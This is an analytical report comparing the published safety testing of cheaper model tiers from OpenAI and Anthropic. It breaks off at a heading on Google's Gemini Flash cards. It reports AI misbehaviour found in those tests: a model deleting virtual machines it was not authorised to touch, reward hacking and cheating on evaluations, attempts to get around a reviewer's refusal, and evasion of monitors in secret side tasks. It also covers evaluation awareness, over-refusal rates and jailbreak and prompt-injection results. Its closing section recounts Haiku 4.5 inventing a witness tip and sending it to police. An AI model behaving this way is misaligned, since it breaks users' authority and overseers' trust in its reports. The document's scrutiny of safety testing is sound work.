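OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), covering Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June, when it opened a limited preview to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The 80-page *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, as the models became broadly available. The cheaper tiers therefore had a published safety report before most people could use them.

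OpenAI treats all three models as High in biology and in cybersecurity, and none as High in AI self-improvement. The evidence in cybersecurity includes 63 hacking challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved. Luna did better on them than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5, and it passed OpenAI's threshold for High. In biology, OpenAI compares models with experts. On one test of 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, all three models exceeded the threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

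Tiers can share a rating without all taking every test. The table shows which tiers took which tests, based on the July card for GPT-5.6 and the September card for GPT-6, including its appendix. A dash means that the card does not include the test or does not list which tiers took it.

| Test | GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra, Luna) | GPT-6 (Astra, Sol, Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests for forbidden content | All | All |
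| Forbidden requests that include images | All | All |
| Requests from users under 18 | – | All |
| Self-harm or violence hinted at over a conversation | – | Astra only |
| Simulated users in distress | All | All |
| Health questions | All | All |
| Jailbreaks | – | All |
| Prompt injection | All | All |
| Factual errors | – | All |
| Overwriting a user's work | All | – |
| Asking before a risky action | All | – |
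| Forecast of content violations in ChatGPT | Sol only | – |
| Forecast of misbehaviour in coding work | Sol only | Astra and Sol |
| Evading restrictions, or hiding failed work | – | All |
| Misbehaviour in realistic office tasks | – | Astra only |
| Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from written reasoning | Sol only | Astra and Sol |
| Whether the model can control its written reasoning | Sol and Terra | Astra and Sol |
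| Biology tests for High | All | All |
| Biology tests for Critical | Sol only | Astra and Sol |
| Automated hacking tests | All | All |
| Long search for flaws in real, well-protected software | Sol only | – |
| AI research tasks | – | All |
| Refusing dangerous biology and hacking requests | All | All |
| Evaluations with outside organisations | Sol only | Astra only |

Of the tests that OpenAI ran only on Sol, the forecast of content violations is the most useful to a business that sends a model millions of requests. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removed GPT-5.5's final answer and had Sol write a new one. Another model then labelled the new answers. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would break its harassment policy. It predicted forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of Sol's turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and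 forbidden answers on mental health in 0.02%, down from 0.03%. When OpenAI checked the method against real GPT-5.5 traffic, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI said it was still expanding the method and had applied it only to Sol.

OpenAI reports scores for Luna only on hard cases, a set it built around conversations its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Luna scored 0.585 on gore, clearly below GPT-5.5's 0.800, and OpenAI acknowledged this decline for the whole series. However, the score does not measure how often a Luna user would see gory material.

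OpenAI's account of how GPT-5.6 behaves as a coding agent also depends on Sol. In simulations of work inside the company, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though such actions remained rare. In one case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and may have lost some of it. OpenAI attributes this tendency to "GPT-5.6" in the card's opening summary, but it ran the simulations only on Sol. The most similar test that includes Luna measures whether a model avoids overwriting a user's changes during a task. Luna scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88.

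OpenAI tested only Sol for the Critical rating in cybersecurity. Sol spent several days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software and produced no complete working attack. OpenAI applied that result to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on its hacking challenges. In biology, it ran the Critical tests on Sol and concluded that none of the three models needed the rating. This reasoning is sound for judging the most a model can do, but not for judging how often it breaks a content rule or exceeds its instructions, since a weaker model may do either more often.

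Outside organisations also concentrated on Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested its biology skills, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute examined hacking, sabotage and how easily a monitor could follow the model's reasoning. Apollo Research tested for deception, and METR tested for the ability to automate AI research. METR detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities robust. The card has no comparable evaluation of Terra or Luna.

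The UK institute also attacked the safeguards around GPT-5.6. In every round it found jailbreaks that worked across many hacking requests, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI does not state which tier the institute attacked, and Luna lacks one of the classifiers that protect Sol and Terra.

Mowshowitz found even the coverage of the flagship thin. In *GPT-5.6*, a review in the newsletter thezvi, he called the preview card "a light read" that lacked much of what Anthropic includes in its cards.

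AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, an assessment by an AI accountability group at Trinity College Dublin, found a public summary of Luna's training data on OpenAI's website but no equivalent for Sol or Terra.

### The August update for ChatGPT

On 6 August, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT and described them in a 28-page supplement, *GPT-5.6* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers got the new Sol. Free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan got a new default model, which by elimination was Luna. The July versions remained in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. The name "GPT-5.6 Luna" now covered two models, each with its own results.

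OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, and the capability tests at the highest. Testing safety at the lowest setting is sensible for a model that gives quick answers to free users, but it makes the August scores hard to compare with those from July. Luna's score on a test of answers for clinicians fell from 55.7 in July to 44.1 in August, which may be due to the new version, the shorter reasoning or both.

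The supplement introduced tests for users under 18, and OpenAI ran all of them on Luna. Luna scored 0.857 on requests about age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, compared with 0.725 for the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. On eating disorders it scored 0.810, up from 0.635. OpenAI described the first result as a gain but also reported no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models.

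In simulated conversations about self-harm, the same GPT-5.5 Instant version scored 0.967, Sol scored 0.901 and Luna scored 0.911. OpenAI called Sol's drop statistically significant and added that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It did not comment on Luna's drop, which was nearly as large, and free users were about to get Luna.

The reporting on prompt injection has a similar gap. OpenAI wrote that both models performed as well as earlier Instant models, but its table has a column only for Sol.

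In one hacking test, OpenAI placed the models in 13 simulated networks and gave each 16 tries to complete an attack. Luna succeeded in eight networks (61.5%), compared with 69.2% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High. Luna passed the threshold for High on the hacking challenges but fell below it on a separate test of attacks on web applications. OpenAI cautiously kept the High rating despite these mixed results.

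OpenAI was less thorough about the other limits. It skipped the self-improvement tests because the new Sol had abilities similar to the July version's, and it gave no separate reason for skipping them on Luna. It ran two of its three Critical-level biology tests, again only on Sol. The third could not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI decides by majority and Sol had already scored below the threshold on the other two.

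### GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and covered only the new flagship. OpenAI added an appendix to the card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the day it launched them. The flagship is rated Critical in cybersecurity, while the appendix rates Sol and Luna High in cybersecurity and biology and below High in self-improvement.

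There is good evidence for Luna's lower rating in cybersecurity. In a test that asks models to exploit recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time at best, while Luna never succeeded. Astra also broke through 10 of 22 barriers meant to confine a program, and Luna broke through one. In biology, Luna exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on only two of the four tests for a High rating, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna had in August, but OpenAI kept the same rating.

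OpenAI said it did not run the Critical-level biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High, and Sol had itself stayed below the Critical thresholds. OpenAI gave a much weaker explanation for leaving Luna out of the tests of control over written reasoning. It cited only precedent, writing that this was "in line with previous system cards".

The tests that OpenAI did run on Luna could be revealing. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, it used a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models:

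| Attacks resisted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Luna scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and much lower than Astra. OpenAI designed the attacks to defeat its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores were expected. It did not report a score for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that GPT-6 Luna replaced. It also cautioned that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. In a separate test, GPT-6 Luna answered 95.8% of harmless questions about advanced biology, down from 98.9% for its predecessor. Still, about a quarter of the biology attacks worked on GPT-6 Luna with the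 outside safeguards off, which a reader could not have learned from Astra's results.

GPT-6 Luna did well on the alignment tests. In one, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems with a trap nearby that they were supposed to leave alone, and Luna never tried to exploit it. In another, the models could come across a message board where what appeared to be fellow agents encouraged them to do things they had no permission to do. In the runs where it found the board, Luna never communicated with these agents or did anything unauthorised, while GPT-6 Sol performed an unauthorised action in 11% of the runs where it found the board. Luna found the board in 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the other models.

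The previous generation's card, published in July, had no results for GPT-5.6 Luna in its alignment section. The September appendix added some. With the safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna had tried to exploit the trap in 19.7% of cases and succeeded in 9.9%. The model had also tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal in 4.3% of runs. OpenAI published these figures 75 days after the July card, when it was already launching a replacement.

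Two of the tests that OpenAI ran only on Astra are also relevant to cheaper models. One uses conversations in which the signs that a user may be planning self-harm or violence are clear only from the whole exchange. Free users could use GPT-6 Luna at launch, and some of them will have conversations like that. The other checks whether the model makes unauthorised purchases, loses data or misbehaves in similar ways during realistic office work, which businesses often give to cheaper models.

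### How the coverage of Luna compares with that of o3-mini

The o3-mini card is about 84,000 characters long. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna covers two models in less than half that length. It is shorter partly because it refers readers to the main card for descriptions of the tests, which loses no information. But much of the appendix, including the long part on monitoring, concerns only Sol.

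The length of OpenAI's reports is a poor guide to how much testing it did. Excluding tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reported roughly 15 tests of o3-mini and nearly 20 of GPT-6 Luna, though the exact totals depend on how one groups the question sets. Several of these Luna tests cover risks that the corresponding o3-mini results did not, such as hostile instructions in web pages, teenage users and agents that ignore restrictions. OpenAI also gave Luna four biology tests, five hacking tests and two AI research tests.

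OpenAI reported no outside testing of Luna in the appendix. For o3-mini, red teamers compared the model with two larger ones, and contestants at Gray Swan tried to jailbreak it. For GPT-6, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan on prompt-injection tests of Astra. The appendix also has no test of social bias, while the o3-mini report has two. Luna's users have more test results than o3-mini's users had, but nearly all of those results come from OpenAI itself.

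One good reason for the change is that o3-mini was among OpenAI's most capable models, while Luna is far from being one. Outside specialists in weapons and hacking have limited time, so they would start with the flagship, Astra, which is the model most likely to help with a serious attack. This argument is less convincing for jailbreaks and prompt injection, where Luna's weaknesses affect the people who use it.

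### The October updates

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has its own web page and PDF. Its tests cover much the same range as those in the September appendix, including difficult requests, users under 18, harmful requests to agents, jailbreaks, prompt injection, factual errors and alignment. It also includes MentalHealthBench, which the September appendix did not.

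The sections on prompt injection and agents are especially relevant to Terra. OpenAI suggests using it to read incoming invoices and enter their details into accounting software, and an attacker could hide instructions in an invoice.

OpenAI also added to GPT-6 Luna's documentation in October. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna that month and a separate "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card" dated 29 October. The addendum's title is confusing because OpenAI had published Luna's original results in an appendix to the Astra card.

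OpenAI also changes its cards after publishing them. The web version of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a change log. In the Astra card, OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 card introduced a set of automated prompt-injection tests, but the GPT-5.6 PDF dated 9 July does not contain them. The date on a card is therefore not always the date OpenAI first published a given result.

By the end of October, a business that wanted to check GPT-6 Luna's safety had to read several documents. The September appendix gave the results at launch, and the main text of the Astra card explained how the tests worked. OpenAI reused GPT-5.6 Luna's safeguards for the new model and referred readers to the GPT-5.6 card for a description of them. The two October updates were separate documents.

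## Anthropic: full reports for Claude Haiku

Anthropic moved its small models from shared reports to separate ones, the reverse of OpenAI's change. In March 2024 it described Claude 3 Haiku in a single model card for all three sizes of Claude 3. Later that year it covered Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an addendum. Little in either document was specific to Haiku's safety. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, was the first Haiku with its own system card, and Haiku 5.5 got one a year later.

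Some of the clearest evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its successor, Haiku 4.5, which uses the older model as a baseline. When the report came out, businesses had been using 3.5 Haiku for 11 months. The model scored poorly on some tests. In long conversations on harmful subjects, it failed up to 25% of the time in certain risk areas, and it cheated on 60% of a set of hard coding problems.

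### Harmful requests and bias

Anthropic began with single requests. Some broke its usage policy, and others were harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.38% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.72% | 4.26% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5 did not differ significantly on harmful requests. The main change was that Haiku 4.5 refused fewer harmless ones. For example, it told parents about the warning signs of radicalisation, which Claude 3.5 Haiku had refused to do. Haiku 4.5 was also slightly less strict about weapons. When asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, while Haiku 4.5 gave caveats and then a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline far too general to help an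 attacker, but said it was working to make refusals more consistent.

In the longer tests, an automated system held conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons and romance scams. Haiku 4.5 failed at most 5% of the time in every category. It was better than its predecessor at detecting when requests from a user who had claimed to be a molecular biologist drifted away from that work.

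To test for political bias, Anthropic asked its models for arguments on both sides of an issue and compared the answers. In standard mode, Haiku 4.5 treated the two sides very differently in 5.3% of cases, compared with 38.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku 4.5 did worse with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Across both modes, its rate was 10%, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

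On a separate test of social bias, Haiku 4.5 improved in one respect and got worse in another. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, it avoided guessing 98.0% of the time, up from 88.8%. When the answer was in the text, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.2%, compared with 90.7% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic published these scores and pointed out the decline but did not explain its cause.

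### Haiku 4.5 as an agent

Anthropic marketed Haiku 4.5 for coding, operating a computer and running as many copies at once, so the agent tests matter a lot. These tests covered malicious requests from users and prompt injection.

Haiku 4.5 refused every request in an older set of malicious coding requests. It refused only 69% of a newer set of 49 prohibited requests, which Anthropic ran in Claude Code, its coding tool. Adding safety instructions to the tool raised that to 96%, but Haiku 4.5 then refused nearly a fifth of the permitted requests in a companion set. Anthropic rewrote the instructions before release. With the final version, the model refused 99% of the malicious requests and helped with 88% of the permitted ones, while Sonnet 4.5 helped with all the permitted ones.

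A business that builds its own coding agent on Haiku does not automatically get those instructions, so the 69% figure is more relevant to it.

The prompt-injection results depend just as much on what surrounds the model. This table gives the share of attacks that failed:

| Setting | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, model alone | 72.2% | 78.0% | 74.3% | – |
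| Operating a computer, with classifiers | 92.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% | – |
| Simulated email, chat and shared documents | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| Command-line tools | 93.4% | 96.0% | 90.6% | 91.6% |

Without classifiers, Haiku 4.5 was the weakest of the three models that could operate a computer, but it was the strongest with them. It was also three points worse than its predecessor at resisting instructions hidden in emails and documents. Anthropic described this result as within the range of previous models and did not single out the drop.

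Gray Swan ran the card's only outside evaluation, a prompt-injection benchmark on which Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among 25 model variants.

Anthropic also measured reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to meet a task's literal requirements but not its purpose. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write the expected answers into the code. One set of problems Anthropic used consists of coding tasks on which earlier Claude models had often cheated. Another consists of impossible tasks, for which the honest response is to give up and tell the user.

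| Share of tasks on which the model cheated | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | 6% | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 30% | 53% | 80% | 33% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to cheat | 23% | 20% | 45% | 5% |

Anthropic summarized these results as roughly a halving of the cheating rate since Claude 3.5 Haiku. That is fair as an average, but in the last row of the table, Haiku 4.5 cheated more than the older model. An explicit instruction to report impossible tasks cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's cheating from 33% to 5%, but cut Haiku 4.5's only from 30% to 23%. Anthropic did not comment on this regression, although it wrote in the same chapter that it was especially concerned about models that ignore such instructions.

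### The audit behind "our safest model yet"

Anthropic said at launch that Haiku 4.5 had a "statistically significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behaviors" than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. It called Haiku 4.5 its safest model yet by this measure.

The claim comes from an automated audit in which Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 as the investigator. Sonnet 4.5 could give the model under test a role, write messages as a user, simulate tools and their outputs, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. The audit of Haiku 4.5 produced 830 transcripts. Sonnet 4.5 then graded each on 18 measures, including deception of users, help with terrorism, drastic actions nobody had asked for, and attempts at self-preservation. The main measure, "misaligned behavior", covers both cooperating with misuse and taking harmful actions unprompted.

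The scores are averages over all the scenarios, including many where a given behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic therefore warned that they are useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of how often a behaviour occurs.

Anthropic was more careful in the system card than in the launch post. It wrote that Haiku 4.5 scored "slightly better" than Sonnet 4.5, but that it was not confident enough in such fine comparisons to be sure the model was an improvement. The reason was evaluation awareness. In 9% of the transcripts, Haiku 4.5 wrote something that clearly suggested it thought it might be in a test, somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over three times as often as Opus 4.1. Anthropic had already filtered these scenarios for realism. In an earlier version of the audit without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was more than seven times that of Opus 4.1.

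A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The statistical significance of Haiku 4.5's better scores makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have scored better because it recognised more of the tests. This problem affects the comparison with Opus 4.1 most, because the two models differ so much in how often they recognised tests. The distortion is probably smaller in the comparison with Sonnet 4.5, but so is the gap between the scores. Sonnet 4.5 was also both the grader and one of the models being compared.

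Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that Haiku 4.5's evaluation awareness was not hiding urgent problems. Two were about a different model, Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved well in real use and whose internal workings Anthropic had examined with encouraging results. The third was that Haiku 4.5 was less capable. Anthropic did not examine Haiku 4.5's internal workings because it wanted to reserve its interpretability researchers for frontier models.

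The audit is good evidence for the weaker claim that Haiku 4.5 did much better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on the overall measure and did not differ greatly from Sonnet 4.5 on any single measure.

Smaller investigations found minor faults. In one, Haiku 4.5 had to choose the best of three anonymous AI models from a table of results and picked Model B. When Anthropic labelled Model A as a Claude model, Haiku 4.5 picked Model A and gave a different justification. It did not favour Claude when the performance gap was large. In another investigation, with no system prompt, it wrote a simple program that recorded keystrokes.

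Anthropic also tested whether Haiku 4.5 could carry out a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor. In one scenario, it had to settle a user's debts to friends and secretly send extra money to somebody else. Without reasoning in writing first, Haiku 4.5 succeeded less often than other recent Claude models. When it did reason in writing, that reasoning usually revealed the secret task. Anthropic chose this test from a broader set that it used on larger models.

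Anthropic also limited its assessment of model welfare, or whether a model might have interests that deserve moral consideration, because it expected no new concerns from a model behind the frontier. It scored the audit transcripts for eight traits and found Haiku 4.5 less emotive and less positive than earlier models, possibly a side effect of training it to flatter users less. Haiku 4.5 was also more willing than its predecessors to take on harmless tasks when it could opt out. Anthropic was surprised by the size of that change and advised caution in interpreting it.

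### The test results Anthropic withheld

Earlier system cards had included results from three groups of extreme scenarios, which tempt a model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder, or frame a person for financial crimes. Anthropic ran all three on Haiku 4.5 but did not publish the full results, because the model often said that it was in a test. The scenarios are close variants of only three stories, and Anthropic suspected that the model recognised them even when it did not say so. Anthropic therefore no longer trusted the results to show how the model would act in a real emergency. Sonnet 4.5 had shown the same problem.

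In a short description, Anthropic said that Haiku 4.5 behaved well almost every time, and that in the handful of bad cases the model may have misunderstood the scenario. Anthropic argued that a good result on this suite proved little, though a bad one would have been concerning.

That reasoning is sound, and it is a better explanation than most developers offer for a missing result. But it is a reason to publish the numbers with a warning, as Anthropic did for the main audit, where the same problem affected 9% of the transcripts. Without the numbers, readers cannot judge whether the handful of bad cases were misunderstandings.

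Anthropic later said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this suite and never resorts to blackmail, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*. The statement may refer only to the blackmail scenario, which would explain the difference from the "almost perfect" rate in the card. The same article reports that Anthropic found that training a model on prompts very similar to the suite's greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve its behaviour in a separate alignment test. A perfect score on these scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations, as Anthropic had argued in 2025.

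### How Haiku 4.5 came to be at Level 2

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under AI Safety Level 2, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were both under the stricter Level 3.

Anthropic based the decision on a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released under Level 2 in May 2025. If Haiku 4.5 was no better than Sonnet 4 at dangerous tasks, Anthropic could release it under the same standard. Anthropic tested several versions of Haiku 4.5, including some it had trained to help with any request, and reported the version with the highest scores in most tests.

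| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software engineering problems solved | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of the five biology tests for Level 3. It did better on the first long virology task, mainly because of the part about designing genetic sequences. Anthropic discounted this result because the model did badly at sequence design in the other long task, and because Opus 4.1 still scored much higher, at 0.85.

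The other exception was a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. It has five criteria, and Sonnet 4 was already at or near the top on four. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5 on the fifth, slightly above the 0.42 scored by Sonnet 4.5, a Level 3 model. Anthropic said that 0.5 was still not a reliable pass. As a precaution, it also ran its Level 4 tests, and Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4 on all of them.

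The software engineering problems stand in for autonomy, and the threshold there was 50%. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking.

All of these tests were automated. Anthropic ran no trials to measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and it had no weapons experts red-team the model. It gave low priority to tests that models had already mastered. It also did not ask government institutes to test Haiku 4.5 before release, though it had for earlier models, because Haiku 4.5 was not at the frontier.

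The Haiku card is much shorter than Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. It is 39 pages long, while the alignment assessment in the Sonnet card begins on page 50. The Sonnet card also covers attacks on simulated networks, hacking challenges from Irregular, alignment testing by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and reports from pilot use inside the company.

Level 2 was probably the right decision on this evidence, because most of the scores are at or below Sonnet 4's and the exceptions are narrow. But any mistake Anthropic had made about Sonnet 4 would also affect this decision, and trials with people might have revealed something that multiple-choice questions and automated grading missed. Anthropic was open about these limits, listing what it had skipped and usually giving a reason. OpenAI did this less consistently for GPT-6 Luna.

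### Haiku 5.5: better scores and a higher risk rating

Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026. The model's page in Anthropic's developer documentation links to a separate system card. Anthropic (2026) gives the main results on its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its safety reports. A dash in the table means that the summary has no figure.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
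|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Permitted security requests helped with | 88.7% | 98.9% | – |
| Harmful tasks on a computer refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Long conversations about elections handled properly (API) | 93% | 99% | – |

Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, is a large improvement over Haiku 4.5, and on two of these tests it refused more harmful requests than Opus 5.5. It is still vulnerable to prompt injection, mostly when it operates a computer through its screen. Attackers succeeded in 24.4% of those cases, compared with 0.2% of coding cases. This weakness is important because Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser use.

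Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 gave harmless answers to 99.71% of harmful requests when given a near-final version of the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. The model wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5.

Haiku 4.5's results show how much the tests have changed. Anthropic had reported an over-refusal rate of 0.02% for the model a year earlier, but in the new tests it refused about 150 times as often. In 2025 it had some of the best scores on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. In a 2026 evaluation, Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, and 58% of the attacker's attempts on coding tasks succeeded against Haiku 4.5. Fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Haiku 5.5. A business that chose Haiku 4.5 based on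 its original card would need to read the Haiku 5.5 card to learn how vulnerable the older model is to newer attacks.

Haiku 5.5 got worse in one area, long conversations about weapons, when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions a business normally gives a model). It improved on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the flagship, reports that Opus improved in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic found remaining weaknesses in Haiku 5.5's conversations about self-harm and eating disorders and advised developers who use the API to add their own safeguards.

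Anthropic's summary of the Haiku card omits the decline on weapons and the weaknesses on self-harm and eating disorders. Its summary for Opus 5.5 does include a small decline in that model's answers about disordered eating. A customer who reads only the Haiku summary gets too favourable a picture of the model.

#### Weapons and hacking

Anthropic's risk rating for Haiku rose in a year. It now treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. The model comes with automated filters to block such help. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under Level 2 because its tests put that model well below the equivalent threshold.

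As in 2025, all the tests behind the rating were automated. On four of them, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Claude Opus 5. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway, so the lack of trials with people matters less here than it did for Haiku 4.5. It is more important for CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic reasoned that Haiku 5.5 had not reached CB-2 because more capable models had not. But Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences in one part of one test, although it struggled to design new sequences from those predictions.

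Haiku 5.5 has the same biological safeguards as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 has broader ones, which also restrict some legitimate research.

Haiku 5.5 has lighter safeguards against hacking than its sibling models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet with the cyber limits Anthropic had reserved for its best models. Haiku 5.5 has tighter limits than Haiku 4.5, but it may help with a wider range of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5, according to Pogorelec. Its limits still block penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission.

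Anthropic has good evidence for treating Haiku differently from its larger models. With the cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed only 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking tasks. Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of them and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%. In 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the pre-release Haiku ran arbitrary code four times.

#### How the testing compares with that of Opus 5.5

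The 2026 Haiku and Opus cards are more alike than the Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 cards were. Anthropic runs the same coding, computer-use and prompt-injection tests on both 2026 models, and both cards discuss capabilities in Section 8. The Haiku 4.5 card had only six sections, and Anthropic reported the ordinary benchmark results in the launch post instead.

The remaining differences mostly concern people and outside organisations. Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion about AI research for Opus 5.5, but it bases the same conclusion for Haiku 5.5 on the fact that Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, had not crossed the threshold. The Haiku card's summary mentions outside organisations only as the makers of prompt-injection tests.

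Anthropic did not rely on the same shortcut for alignment. It wrote that a less capable model can still pose a risk by acting in ways its developer did not intend, and it tested how well Haiku 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task. In one version, where a monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of the attempts it did make.

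### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, two days after the launch of Haiku 5.5, Anthropic disclosed that Haiku 4.5 had sent a false murder tip to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July. Anthropic was at the time running an automated exercise in which the model had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them.

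One of those pages was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Haiku 4.5 filled it in, writing that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

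The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

Little in the Haiku 4.5 card would have prepared a reader for this. The agent tests covered harmful requests from users and hidden instructions from attackers, but the Philadelphia case involved neither. Anthropic had set a harmless-sounding task, and the model made up a witness statement to complete it. The card has no separate test of how often Haiku 4.5 invents facts, although Anthropic mentioned hallucinations among the familiar faults it saw in partly trained versions of the model.

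The closest measure is "unexpected initiative" in the alignment audit, which covers drastic actions that nobody requested. Haiku 4.5 did about as well on it as Sonnet 4.5. But the audit used simulated settings, and its 830 transcripts covered many kinds of misconduct, so it could easily miss a rare failure on an ordinary web form. The reward-hacking results are less directly relevant, but they show that Haiku 4.5 sometimes completed a task by improper means when it should have stopped, even after being told not to. Evaluation awareness might also have contributed, since a model that often suspects it is being tested could mistake a real form for part of a test, but this is speculation.

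Anthropic's agent tests for the next model, Haiku 5.5, have much the same scope. In its summary of the model's card, Anthropic again describes two risks for agents: harmful requests from users and attacks from outside.

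## Google's short model cards for Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite

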